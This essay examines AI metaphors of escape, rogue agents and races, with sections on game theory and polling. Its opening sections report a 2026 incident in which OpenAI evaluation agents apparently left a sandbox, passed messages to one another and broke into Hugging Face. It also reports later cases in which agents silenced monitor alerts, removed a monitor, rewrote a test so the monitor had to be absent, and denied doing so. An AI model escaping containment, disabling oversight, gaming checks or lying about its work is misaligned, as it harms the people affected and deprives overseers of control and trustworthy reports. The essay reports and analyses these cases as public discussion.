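Measures against misuse hindered the victim during the incident. Hugging Face first tried to use commercial models to analyse the attacker's commands, but the providers' filters blocked the requests. The filters cannot distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), so the company turned to an open-weight model. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Zvi Mowshowitz had little sympathy, since Hugging Face could have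 applied in advance to the programmes that give trusted defenders fuller access.

### An AI that breaks out

OpenAI published its first account on 21 July as *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026). The title is about two companies working together, and the account contains neither "escape" nor "rogue". It describes the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and discloses that the company had deliberately left safeguards off. The following day the German broadcaster DW published Fatimah's (2026) *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, which attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI although the company's account had not used it.

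Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, noted that many observers thought OpenAI was trying to shift the blame to its AI. They had some grounds, because the models are the subject of nearly every sentence about the attack. Other writers made the company the subject. Time published Booth (2026), *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, and the research group Epoch AI went further by naming OpenAI as the hacker in the title of Barry (2026), *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*.

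"Escape" makes people ask who was looking after the cage, as they would if a tiger got out of a zoo. "Rogue" instead directs attention to the individual that misbehaved, which makes the institution look less responsible. After Barings bank collapsed in 1995, newspapers called Nick Leeson a rogue trader, although his managers had let him run both the trading desk and the office that recorded its trades.

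The security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan used the metaphor of a laboratory accident in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, writing in July that OpenAI's science experiment had "escaped the lab". They report that the company switched off the filters, that nobody told the AI to attack Hugging Face and that it acted without malice. They also compare it to a genie that grants wishes literally. They call the instructions "fine", which is hard to accept now that OpenAI has disclosed how many of the tasks had never been solved by any model.

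As the story spread, "swarm" went from describing the computers used in the attack to describing the agents themselves. In July, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agent Went Rogue, Broke Out of Testing Sandbox* quoted Hugging Face's description of an attack run across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" (temporary computers). In August, OpenAI published messages in which some of the agents called themselves a swarm. A columnist in South Africa then wrote, in the Sunday Times' *The AI Pandora's Box is open*, of agents ganging up like the Crips and the Bloods and making a break for it on their tricycles. According to *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026), the American congressman Ted Lieu wrote that the agents had a leader and "kamikaze agents".

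In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, Eryk Salvaggio objects that "1,200 agents" means one model run 1,200 times. He would call the models "off leash" at most. His objection fairly corrects the image of an army gathering, since about 95% of the agents involved came from the one research model.

But some sceptics also leave out facts. Kaplan calls it ridiculous to say that the agents collaborated, and Higgins writes that they coordinated as instructed. According to OpenAI, agents with separate tasks found their own way to communicate, shared what they discovered and adopted one another's goals. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then continued after another agent posted the word "GO". Others read the board and refused to take part.

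Some of the most detailed accounts differ on four facts. OpenAI did not disclose the last three until August, so outsiders writing in July could hardly have included them.

| Fact | OpenAI, July | Schneier and Raghavan, July | OpenAI, August | Sunday Times | Townhall, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had switched off safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Staff saw warning signs and testing went on | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
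| Agents passed messages to one another | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some agents refused to join in | No | No | Yes | No | No |

### When "escape" hides a decision

In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley compared the models to a dog. If an owner throws a ball with the garden gate open and the dog fetches one from the park, he argued, nobody says the dog has gone rogue. The Swedish academic Olle Häggström found this misleading. In *Going rogue*, he argues that an AI can do catastrophic damage while pursuing exactly the goal it was given, so the absence of a private agenda should not reassure us.

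Häggström is right about that, and the gate is also a poor comparison, because OpenAI had shut it and nobody knew the latch was faulty. An open door better describes some smaller intrusions in the same incident, where the models used login details that people had left in public view.

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, argues that AI companies are responsible for what their models do and also do not fully control them. Most of the dispute over the word "escape" comes from assuming that only one of these can be true. The word is informative when a system gets past a barrier that people had put up and had reason to trust, by steps that nobody chose. That reasonably describes the first unauthorised internet access in May.

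Saying only that the agents broke out is a poor description of July, because it leaves out OpenAI's decisions. By then OpenAI had seen agents get out, made partial repairs and chosen to restart the tests, and the agents then found a new way out. OpenAI had also left off a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, although it was already using that monitor on much of its other work. The company estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

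The company also cannot call the danger unimaginable. The Stack reported that, two weeks before the attack, one of the company's engineers had publicly described its precautions against almost exactly this scenario. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune (2026) that developers had long expected such an incident and still did not know how to prevent one.

Toner's second point counts against Nguyen and colleagues, who write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI rebuilt the package service in early July, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July. This is evidence that at least one of the company's controls failed almost at once.

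The choice of words may matter in court. The malware researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime only if somebody does it knowingly, and if the AI did the hacking, it is hard to say who knew. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating. Nguyen and colleagues want them to begin with management's decisions, because an inquiry into why the model misbehaved could help the company's defence.

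The published evidence is already more about the agents' behaviour than about the safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated that behaviour with OpenAI's cooperation, but METR's report did not cover how effective the safeguards were.

Stressing human failure doesn't settle what the remedy should be either. Townhall uses much the same facts as Nguyen and colleagues to argue against expanding government authority over AI. This is a strange conclusion to draw from a story about careless people, since carelessness is one of the main things safety regulation is meant to deal with.

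### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases, neither of which involved an escape. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes them. On 3 October a researcher asked an agent to gather employee feedback from Slack, a workplace chat service, and told it not to post anything there while searching. When a safety monitor stalled, the agent first concluded that the instruction not to post did not cover safety alerts, then reversed itself and had a second agent suppress them. The monitor went on recording, but no human received its warnings.

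The 6 October case looks worse. An agent copying part of another program removed the monitor, although another agent had told it never to do so. It also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

Journalists described this with different verbs. According to Engadget's headline, the agents disabled their monitoring systems, while according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, they weakened one. "Disabled" is accurate for the second case but too strong for the first, where only the alerts stopped.

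The larger disagreement is about whether the agents misread their instructions or tend to evade oversight. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. On the benign reading, an agent persisting with a job treats a routine instruction as permission to remove whatever is in the way. That could explain the silenced alerts, but it explains the false denial less well, because the denial came after the work was done.

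OpenAI plans to test the question with paired evaluations, presumably identical tasks in which the obstacle is a monitor in one version and an ordinary component in the other. An agent that removes both equally often is overzealous, while one that mostly removes monitors has a more specific and more worrying tendency.

The rival explanations are both about the agents, but people at OpenAI had also chosen to let the agents launch new jobs and edit the monitoring on them. OpenAI had already seen several agents launch jobs with monitoring turned off. An automatic reviewer was supposed to block attempts to get round security measures, but OpenAI gave it specific instructions about this kind of monitoring only after these cases.

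## The race between countries and companies

People who ask AI developers to slow down often hear that somebody else will get there first. This answer presents countries or companies as rivals in a race to reach advanced AI. The runners are usually the United States and China, or companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the track is technical progress. Many speakers place the finish line at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. In this metaphor, the first to finish wins, everyone else loses, and only speed matters.

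If AI development is a race, slowing down means losing, and a safety rule handicaps one's own side. Blame also becomes hard to assign, because a company that rushes out a harmful model can say that its rivals left it no choice, and its rivals can say the same. In this picture, governments and companies are the only actors, and they can decide only how fast to move.

The race metaphor is weakest where it implies a finish line. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen finds the metaphor unsatisfactory because it suggests that one country will cross such a line first and may gain a decisive edge. He quotes Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology and prefers to say that the two countries need to "win the AI future". For Wang, that includes generating more electricity and getting ordinary companies to use AI, so a country could build the best model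 and still do badly. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* separates a race to use AI for national security from a race to spread it through the economy. It argues that slow procurement holds the United States back in the first, whatever its laboratories achieve. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) suggests that other countries' military spending may soon challenge the assumption that only two competitors matter.

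*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how an AI race, unlike a running race, could end with no winner. If AI far more capable than people escapes human control, everyone loses, including the country that built it.

Speakers who use the race metaphor rarely mention officials, although organised races have them. When a Formula One track becomes dangerous, a safety car comes out, and the drivers must slow down behind it without overtaking. Nobody loses a place because everyone slows down, but the leader loses their gap and may well object. Someone who wants an international agreement on AI could accept the race metaphor and argue that the agreement would work like a safety car.

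### Races, arms races and ordinary competition

A race ends when somebody reaches a goal fixed in advance, but an arms race has no finish line. Two states build weapons because each sees the other building them, and both may end up poorer and less safe. They stop when they sign a treaty, go to war or run out of money. In ordinary competition, such as the car market, several companies can prosper at once, and the one that comes second this year may come first next year.

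AI development has something of all three. Companies that sell chatbots compete in the ordinary way. Armies are in something like an arms race when they buy AI for drones and command systems because a rival is doing so. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments cannot count AI the way they count planes and missiles. Each side may therefore misjudge the other's strength, and both could enter a war expecting to win. Inspectors would also have more trouble checking compliance with a treaty.

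The word "race", taken strictly, fits only if the first to cross some threshold gains a lasting advantage. People in Silicon Valley call this a "decisive strategic advantage", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead big enough to allow world domination. They usually mean an AI that improves itself so quickly that nobody can catch up. Wang doubts this, because Chinese laboratories are close behind and would probably soon match any American breakthrough, much as the Soviet Union followed the United States with the atomic bomb.

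Roggeveen replies that the answer depends on the circumstances. The race for the bomb mattered during the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany or Japan had built it first. It is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. So anyone who calls AI a race in this strict sense is predicting how powerful the technology will be and how close the rivals are to war, though most people who use the word probably don't intend to predict either.

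### From 2017 to "whoever wins"

Journalists were using the image before governments took it up. CSET's *Mainframes*, a study from a Georgetown University research centre, searched more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. It looked for any description of AI as a contest, including "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". The number of articles with such language grew, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015. Most writers used the image to explain events. The Americans who most often used it to call for change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

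In 2017 China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research its author did with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, describes what followed in Washington. A defence contractor and a think tank sponsored an article comparing the contest with the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Three years later a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips in October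 2022.

In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire AGI. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America had to win "the AI War". That July the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. The plan opens by placing the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and calls for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state laws on AI.

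President Trump described AI as a contest to be won in a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026, in which he renamed the technology "super intelligence". *Trump* (2026), an article on the conservative website RedState, quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins super intelligence, wins." He promised to encourage the technology and not to rein it in, though he also said that his government would be very careful and that the Department of Justice would watch closely. The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he rejected international supervision and compared the warnings of AI safety advocates to warnings about climate change.

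A RedState writer turned the race into an arms race by calling data centres the dreadnought battleships of our time. The writer counted 376 Chinese data centres that support AI and at least 4,767 American data centres. These counts are a poor measure of computing power because they treat large and small data centres as equal.

American officials under both Biden and Trump spoke of an AI race, but their views of what winning meant changed. Transformer reports that influential officials under Biden thought the aim was to reach AGI first, so it made sense to deny China chips. Trump's advisers were divided on whether AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said winning meant the world would run on American technology, which is an argument for selling chips abroad. Nvidia, which makes the chips, agreed that America wins by sharing. People can invoke the race to argue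 for either withholding chips from China or selling them there, so the word by itself gives a government little guidance.

### Critics of the rhetoric

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) was among the first papers to treat talk of a race as a danger separate from the race itself. A race could tempt developers to neglect safety and could make conflict more likely, but people who merely believe they are in one may behave the same way and so bring it about. The paper looks for other descriptions of the rush to develop AI that would encourage cooperation. CNAS, a Washington think tank, similarly argued in a 2019 commentary that the greater danger for each country is that the perception of a race will lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

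In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, Kerry McInerney (2024) criticises how American journalists describe China in the AI race. McInerney followed press coverage through daily news alerts in 2022 and 2023, and argues that it turns a contest over technology into a clash between civilisations, which makes cooperation seem impossible. McInerney also finds an old stereotype of Asian rivals as devious and brutal, and compares the coverage with the American panic about Japanese carmakers in the 1980s. Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, was murdered during that panic in 1982. A later parallel is the Justice Department's China Initiative of 2018 to 2022, which looked for Chinese spies in American research institutions and, in McInerney's view, put people of Chinese descent under suspicion.

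McInerney interpreted a selection of articles, so the study cannot show how common such language is or how much harm it does. Not every criticism of the Chinese government is an attack on Chinese people. But the objection does identify a problem with the race metaphor. The metaphor treats a country as one runner with one aim, which makes it easy to miss that "China" in these sentences can mean a government, a company in Hangzhou or a graduate student in Ohio.

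A third criticism concerns who benefits. Transformer gives a long list of cases in which companies used China to argue for something they wanted anyway:

- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his organisation needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, because it would let China take the lead.
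- In its comments on the plan that became *Winning the Race*, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times. It cited the need to beat China in support of faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data.

Politicians use the argument too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules. The paper calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice".

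A company can profit from an argument that is also correct. Transformer accepts that some of the people who warn about China sincerely believe what they say. It also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has funded CSET and RAND, two research organisations that, by its account, seem to have helped shape the thinking behind Biden's China policy. The critics are less independent of one another than a list of their works suggests, since Ó hÉigeartaigh worked on both the 2018 paper and the research behind Transformer's article. The lobbying record is best treated as a reason to check each claim about China, some of which turn out to be sound.

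### How real the rivalry is

Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), writes that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and in his view the race to AGI that does exist is mostly among American companies.

Much of the public evidence suggests that China is not racing to build AGI or superintelligence. According to Transformer, the government's main AI strategy, called AI+, does not mention either one. It aims to spread AI through industry, help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions only exploring paths to general AI. Chinese officials compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, and they have not gathered the country's computing power into one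 place, as a national push for AGI would probably require. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

There is evidence that the rivalry between China and the United States is real. China's 2017 plan set a date for leadership, and the heads of the leading Chinese developers DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI. The United States has restricted chip exports for four years and is still tightening the rules. Since 19 November 2026, American suppliers have needed licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Countries that regard each other as rivals can hinder each other in this way, which runners in a race are not allowed to do.

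Chinese models are also close behind. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models available to the public by about three months, and the best American open-weight model trailed them by about six. Epoch AI had estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. These comparisons leave out models that the leading American companies have not released, so the true gap is probably wider. It is still small enough that American officials could worry about it without being lobbied.

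An official can accept these figures without accepting the race metaphor. The figures would be frightening if a three-month lead were enough to dominate the world. But if the follower has something nearly as good three months later, second place is worth a great deal, and the contest looks more like ordinary competition. Public strategy documents cannot show whether governments are racing either, because a government that wanted to keep a crash programme secret would leave it out of them.

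The size of the gap also affects what the United States could do alone. If the leaders in the race are all American companies, American law could slow them all at once, and none would lose ground to another. Competition from Chinese laboratories would limit how long the slowdown could last. Dario Amodei's call in November 2026 to pace the frontier came with a delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next model, well within a three-month lead. A year's delay would need Chinese cooperation, or a belief that Chinese developers make much of their progress by learning from American models and would slow down too.

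Talk of a race can make that cooperation harder to get. Transformer reports that *Winning the Race* came out while Chinese and foreign specialists were meeting in Shanghai. One Chinese participant said its first line made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is one person's account, but it describes how such talk could lead a country that was not racing to start.

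### Why "winner takes all" matters

The belief that the winner takes everything can make careless development look rational, even to developers who would all prefer to be careful. A small game shows how, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates for real companies or countries.

Two developers each choose whether to be careful or fast. A working advanced AI is worth 100 to whoever builds it first, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. They avoid disaster 95% of the time if both are careful, 75% if only one is fast, and 60% if both are fast. A fast developer facing a careful one finishes first 90% of the time. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first.

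Suppose the loser gets nothing. If both developers are careful, each can expect 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 = 47.5. If one switches to fast development, it can expect 0.75 × 0.9 × 100 = 67.5, and the careful one can expect 0.75 × 0.1 × 100 = 7.5. If both are fast, each can expect 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30.

Now suppose the loser gets 70 if there is no disaster, perhaps because it can use the winner's technology or build its own a few months later. Two careful developers can then each expect 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70) = 80.75. The other results change in the same way.

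| Choices | Loser gets 0 | Loser gets 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 47.5 each | 80.75 each |
| One fast, one careful | Fast 67.5, careful 7.5 | Fast 72.75, careful 54.75 |
| Both fast | 30 each | 51 each |

When the loser gets nothing, each side does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Going fast yields 67.5 instead of 47.5 against a careful rival, and 30 instead of 7.5 against a fast one. So both go fast and get 30 each, although they would have got 47.5 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When the loser gets 70, each side does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. Care yields 80.75 instead of 72.75 against a careful rival, and 54.75 instead of 51 against a fast one. The difference comes entirely from the value of second place, since the technology is as dangerous as before and going fast wins just as often.

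With these numbers, speed is always the better choice if the loser gets less than 50, and care is always better if the loser gets more than 60. Between 50 and 60, each developer does best by copying the other. Each would be careful if it were sure its rival would be too, so inspections might be enough to keep both safe. Below 50, each would want to cheat even on a rival it trusted, so an agreement would need penalties.

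Winner-takes-all stakes produce this result only if haste also gives a large enough head start. If a fast developer beat a careful one only 55% of the time, being careful would be the better choice even if the loser got nothing. Against a careful rival, a careful developer would earn 47.5 and a fast one 41.25. Against a fast rival, they would earn 33.75 and 30.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a more general model of the race, in which any number of teams can compete. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is high, capability matters more to winning than reducing safety does.

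Their model uses enmity, e, to measure how much a team loses if a rival succeeds. A team receives 1 for its own success, 1 − e for a rival's, and 0 for a disaster. An enmity of 1 therefore matches the game in which the loser gets nothing, and an enmity of 0.3 matches the one in which the loser gets 70. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each settles on a safety level of µ/(en), or on full safety if that figure is above 1.

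With two teams, a µ of 1 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.3, the formula gives a safety level above 1, so both teams take every precaution and there is no disaster. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80% at an enmity of 1 and about 33% at an enmity of 0.3.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that more information raises the risk of disaster. For two bitter rivals with µ at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, whether each learns only its own capability or both capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. Public rankings of AI models provide this sort of information. But secrecy, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, makes it harder to build the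 trust that an agreement needs.

The model is too simple to forecast anything. It has no regulator, it lets each team choose its precautions only once, and it assumes that safety always slows development, though real precautions sometimes make a product more useful. It is useful for showing which facts would matter. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, add that in a winner-takes-all contest where every entrant has to pay for its own research, only the most competitive teams will take part. That limits the danger from having many teams, though two determined teams are enough to produce the bad result.

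Enmity is partly a matter of opinion, so rhetoric can raise it. The investor Marc Andreessen has written that the greatest single risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not. A developer who believes this will see a rival's success as little better than a disaster, or even as worse than one, a possibility that Armstrong and colleagues set aside. The developer then has good reason to hurry, even if the race was never winner-takes-all. In the game, the danger that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described would work this way.

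Rendall and colleagues write that belief in a single winner could also lead a state that expects to lose everything to attack before its rival reaches the finish line. They think governments are unlikely to bomb data centres now, because many of them still regard superintelligence as science fiction and both leading countries have nuclear weapons, but that the risk would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. A lead might also bring less than either side imagines. Spies could steal the technology, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from very advanced AI. If governments believed this, second place would seem safer.

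### What Americans think about the race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether messages about an arms race change people's minds. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The researchers then assigned people at random to read nothing more, or to read one of three short news articles:

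- A nationalist article argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior security official.
- An article about risk warned that the arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- An article about common humanity gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of everyone.

Everyone then rated two statements. One favoured more investment in military AI even if it worsened the arms race. The other favoured cooperation with China, including common safety standards, even if America had to give up some of its advantages.

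On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. Their answers on the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Only the article about risk had a clear effect, reducing support for military investment. Its readers were also more likely to see the two policies as incompatible. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an online chapter of the same study, puts the reduction in support at 27%, while the report's summary calls it slight. The 27% may refer to movement along the answer scale rather than the share of supporters lost.

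This is weak evidence about the metaphor itself. Every participant read the words "arms race", including those who saw no article, so no group went without the phrase. The experiment compared arguments that people might hear once they accept the image. Perhaps the nationalist article changed nothing because participants had already read in the opening prompt that they should worry about China. It is harder to explain why a warning of war reduced support for military spending when it was attributed to Musk but not when it was attributed to Hawking. That difference is a reason for caution about the one positive result.

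Recent polls by Pew Research Center (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026) and RAND (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025) asked Americans how important it is for the United States to lead in AI. A Change Research poll, described in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), made people choose between the lead and stricter rules.

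| Survey | When and whom | What people had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important it is for the US to lead, in words | 43% extremely or very; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all |
| RAND | Spring 2025, 2,000 adults | How important it is for the US to lead, from 0 to 10 | 37% chose 10; 72% chose 6 or more |
| Swartz | April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | A choice between stricter rules and possibly losing the lead to China | A majority chose stricter rules |

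The results of Pew and RAND are closer than their headlines. Adding Pew's "somewhat" group gives 77% who consider leading at least somewhat important, compared with RAND's 72% in the upper part of its scale. RAND asked whether the public regards AI as a "must-win" contest and answered with a resounding yes. That conclusion goes further than its survey questions, which mentioned no trade-offs. Someone can rate leadership 10 out of 10 and still be unwilling to give up safety rules for it.

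When the pollster mentions the possible loss of America's lead, as in Swartz's question, most people choose rules, and even among Republicans more favour regulation than oppose it. But in a March 2025 survey by the same firm, most voters also wanted to keep the lead and slow China down. Americans apparently want both regulation and the lead, much as they did in 2018. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported on another poll, from March 2026, in which guardrails were more popular than the belief that America needs to lead China in technology. A coalition of actors, musicians and writers who want protection from AI commissioned that poll, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion.

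Many people also seem to be wrong about who is ahead. Pew found that 36% think China is more advanced in AI and 12% think the United States is, while a third are unsure. According to Raschka's figures, the best public American models are ahead. The error resembles the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly feared that the Soviet Union had more missiles. People who think America is already behind might want it to speed up, or might see less to lose from a strict law.

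Change Research's forced choice has its own bias, because it includes the race metaphor's assumption that stricter rules slow progress. A voter who thought good rules would help American companies, for instance by making customers trust them, could not say so. Nor could anyone choose a slowdown in both countries at once. Zhang and Dafoe's second statement, from 2018, came closer to offering that option because it included common safety standards, and people weakly agreed with it.

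## The race between power and wisdom

In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2016) describes a race between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which people manage it, rather than between countries or companies. He writes that life may flourish for billions of years if wisdom wins, and that humanity goes extinct if it loses. He wrote the essay for the website Edge, which had asked its contributors for the most interesting recent scientific news. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

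The race metaphor implies that a safety rule handicaps one's own side when the runners are rivals, but that the same rule helps everybody when the runners are power and wisdom. Everybody should want wisdom to win, and no side has to lose to another for that to happen.

Tegmark's race has no finish line. People will keep inventing things, and wisdom has to be ahead each time a dangerous invention arrives. A sea wall is a closer comparison, because it has to be higher than the water at every tide, not just on average.

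### Wells, von Neumann and Bostrom

The idea is about a century old. In *The Outline of History* (1920), written just after the First World War, H. G. Wells wrote that human history was becoming more and more "a race between education and catastrophe". He thought nations that learned a common history would find it easier to live in peace, so schools could supply the education that was falling behind.

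The mathematician John von Neumann was less hopeful about remedies. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", which was mainly about nuclear weapons and control of the climate. Von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them, and that there is no cure for progress. He trusted in a long series of small, correct decisions, made day by day, and noted that humanity had come through similar tests before. In 1978 the astronomer Carl Sagan considered the possibility that people have seen no sign of alien civilisations because they destroy themselves soon after developing advanced technology, but he thought it too early to despair.

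Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares humanity, faced with the prospect of AI that rapidly improves itself, to small children playing with a bomb. A sensible child would put the bomb down and fetch an adult, but there are many children, each with a trigger, and no adults. The children are not getting wiser as they play, so the obvious advice is to stop, whereas someone who pictures a race between power and wisdom will first think of gaining wisdom faster.

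### Learning from mistakes

Tegmark's case for putting wisdom first has five steps:

1. Technology becomes more powerful at an increasing rate, because each breakthrough helps people make the next one.
2. People have mostly learned to manage it by making mistakes. They had fires before they had fire extinguishers, and car crashes before they had seat belts.
3. This works only as long as people can survive the mistakes and correct them.
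4. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and very capable AI, the first serious mistake might be the last.
5. People therefore have to work out how to manage these technologies in advance.

The second step overstates how well the old method worked. Tegmark says it was all right for wisdom to lag, because it would catch up when needed. But the United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, about sixty years after the first Model T, and by then crashes were killing about 50,000 Americans a year.

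The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, and nuclear weapons support that step only in part. Tegmark mentions more than a dozen times when the world came close to nuclear war by accident. People did learn from some near misses. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line. An optimist can count this as learning from mistakes, though a pessimist can reply that the mistakes happened to be survivable.

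In *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us*, an article from NHPR public radio, Tegmark compared AI safety research to the Apollo programme, saying its leaders thought through everything that could go wrong before sending astronauts to the Moon. They missed some risks, and in January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, after which NASA redesigned the cabin and its hatch. Apollo is a good example of careful planning, but it also depended on learning from a disaster that the programme survived.

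AI's mistakes so far have been recoverable. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 did little economic damage, and it persuaded companies to change their practices. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, people can still learn from small mistakes, but they have less and less time to do so before a large one. This version of Tegmark's claim is more defensible than the one about a single first mistake. But it fails if an AI behaves well while it is weak and badly once it is strong, because the small mistakes that people could have learned from never occur.

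### From "impossible" to a pause

People can help wisdom win the race by speeding it up or by slowing technology down. Tegmark rejected the second approach in a 2017 interview for the radio programme Science Friday, which the news outlet The World wrote up. He said that he did not think people should try to stop technology, and that he thought it was impossible. He also said that everything that makes the present better than the Stone Age came from technology.

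In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, which Tegmark signed, asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree, but no leading laboratory paused.

The two positions are less contradictory than they look. The letter asked for a halt only to the largest and least predictable systems, not to AI development in general. In 2017 Tegmark already wanted a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, like those against biological and chemical weapons, so he believed even then that people could refuse particular uses of a technology. By the time of the letter, he wanted to hold back a line of research as well as a weapon made from it.

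Amodei thinks the pause "made little sense back then", because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to study human psychology. Today's models, however, provide plenty of evidence about what goes wrong.

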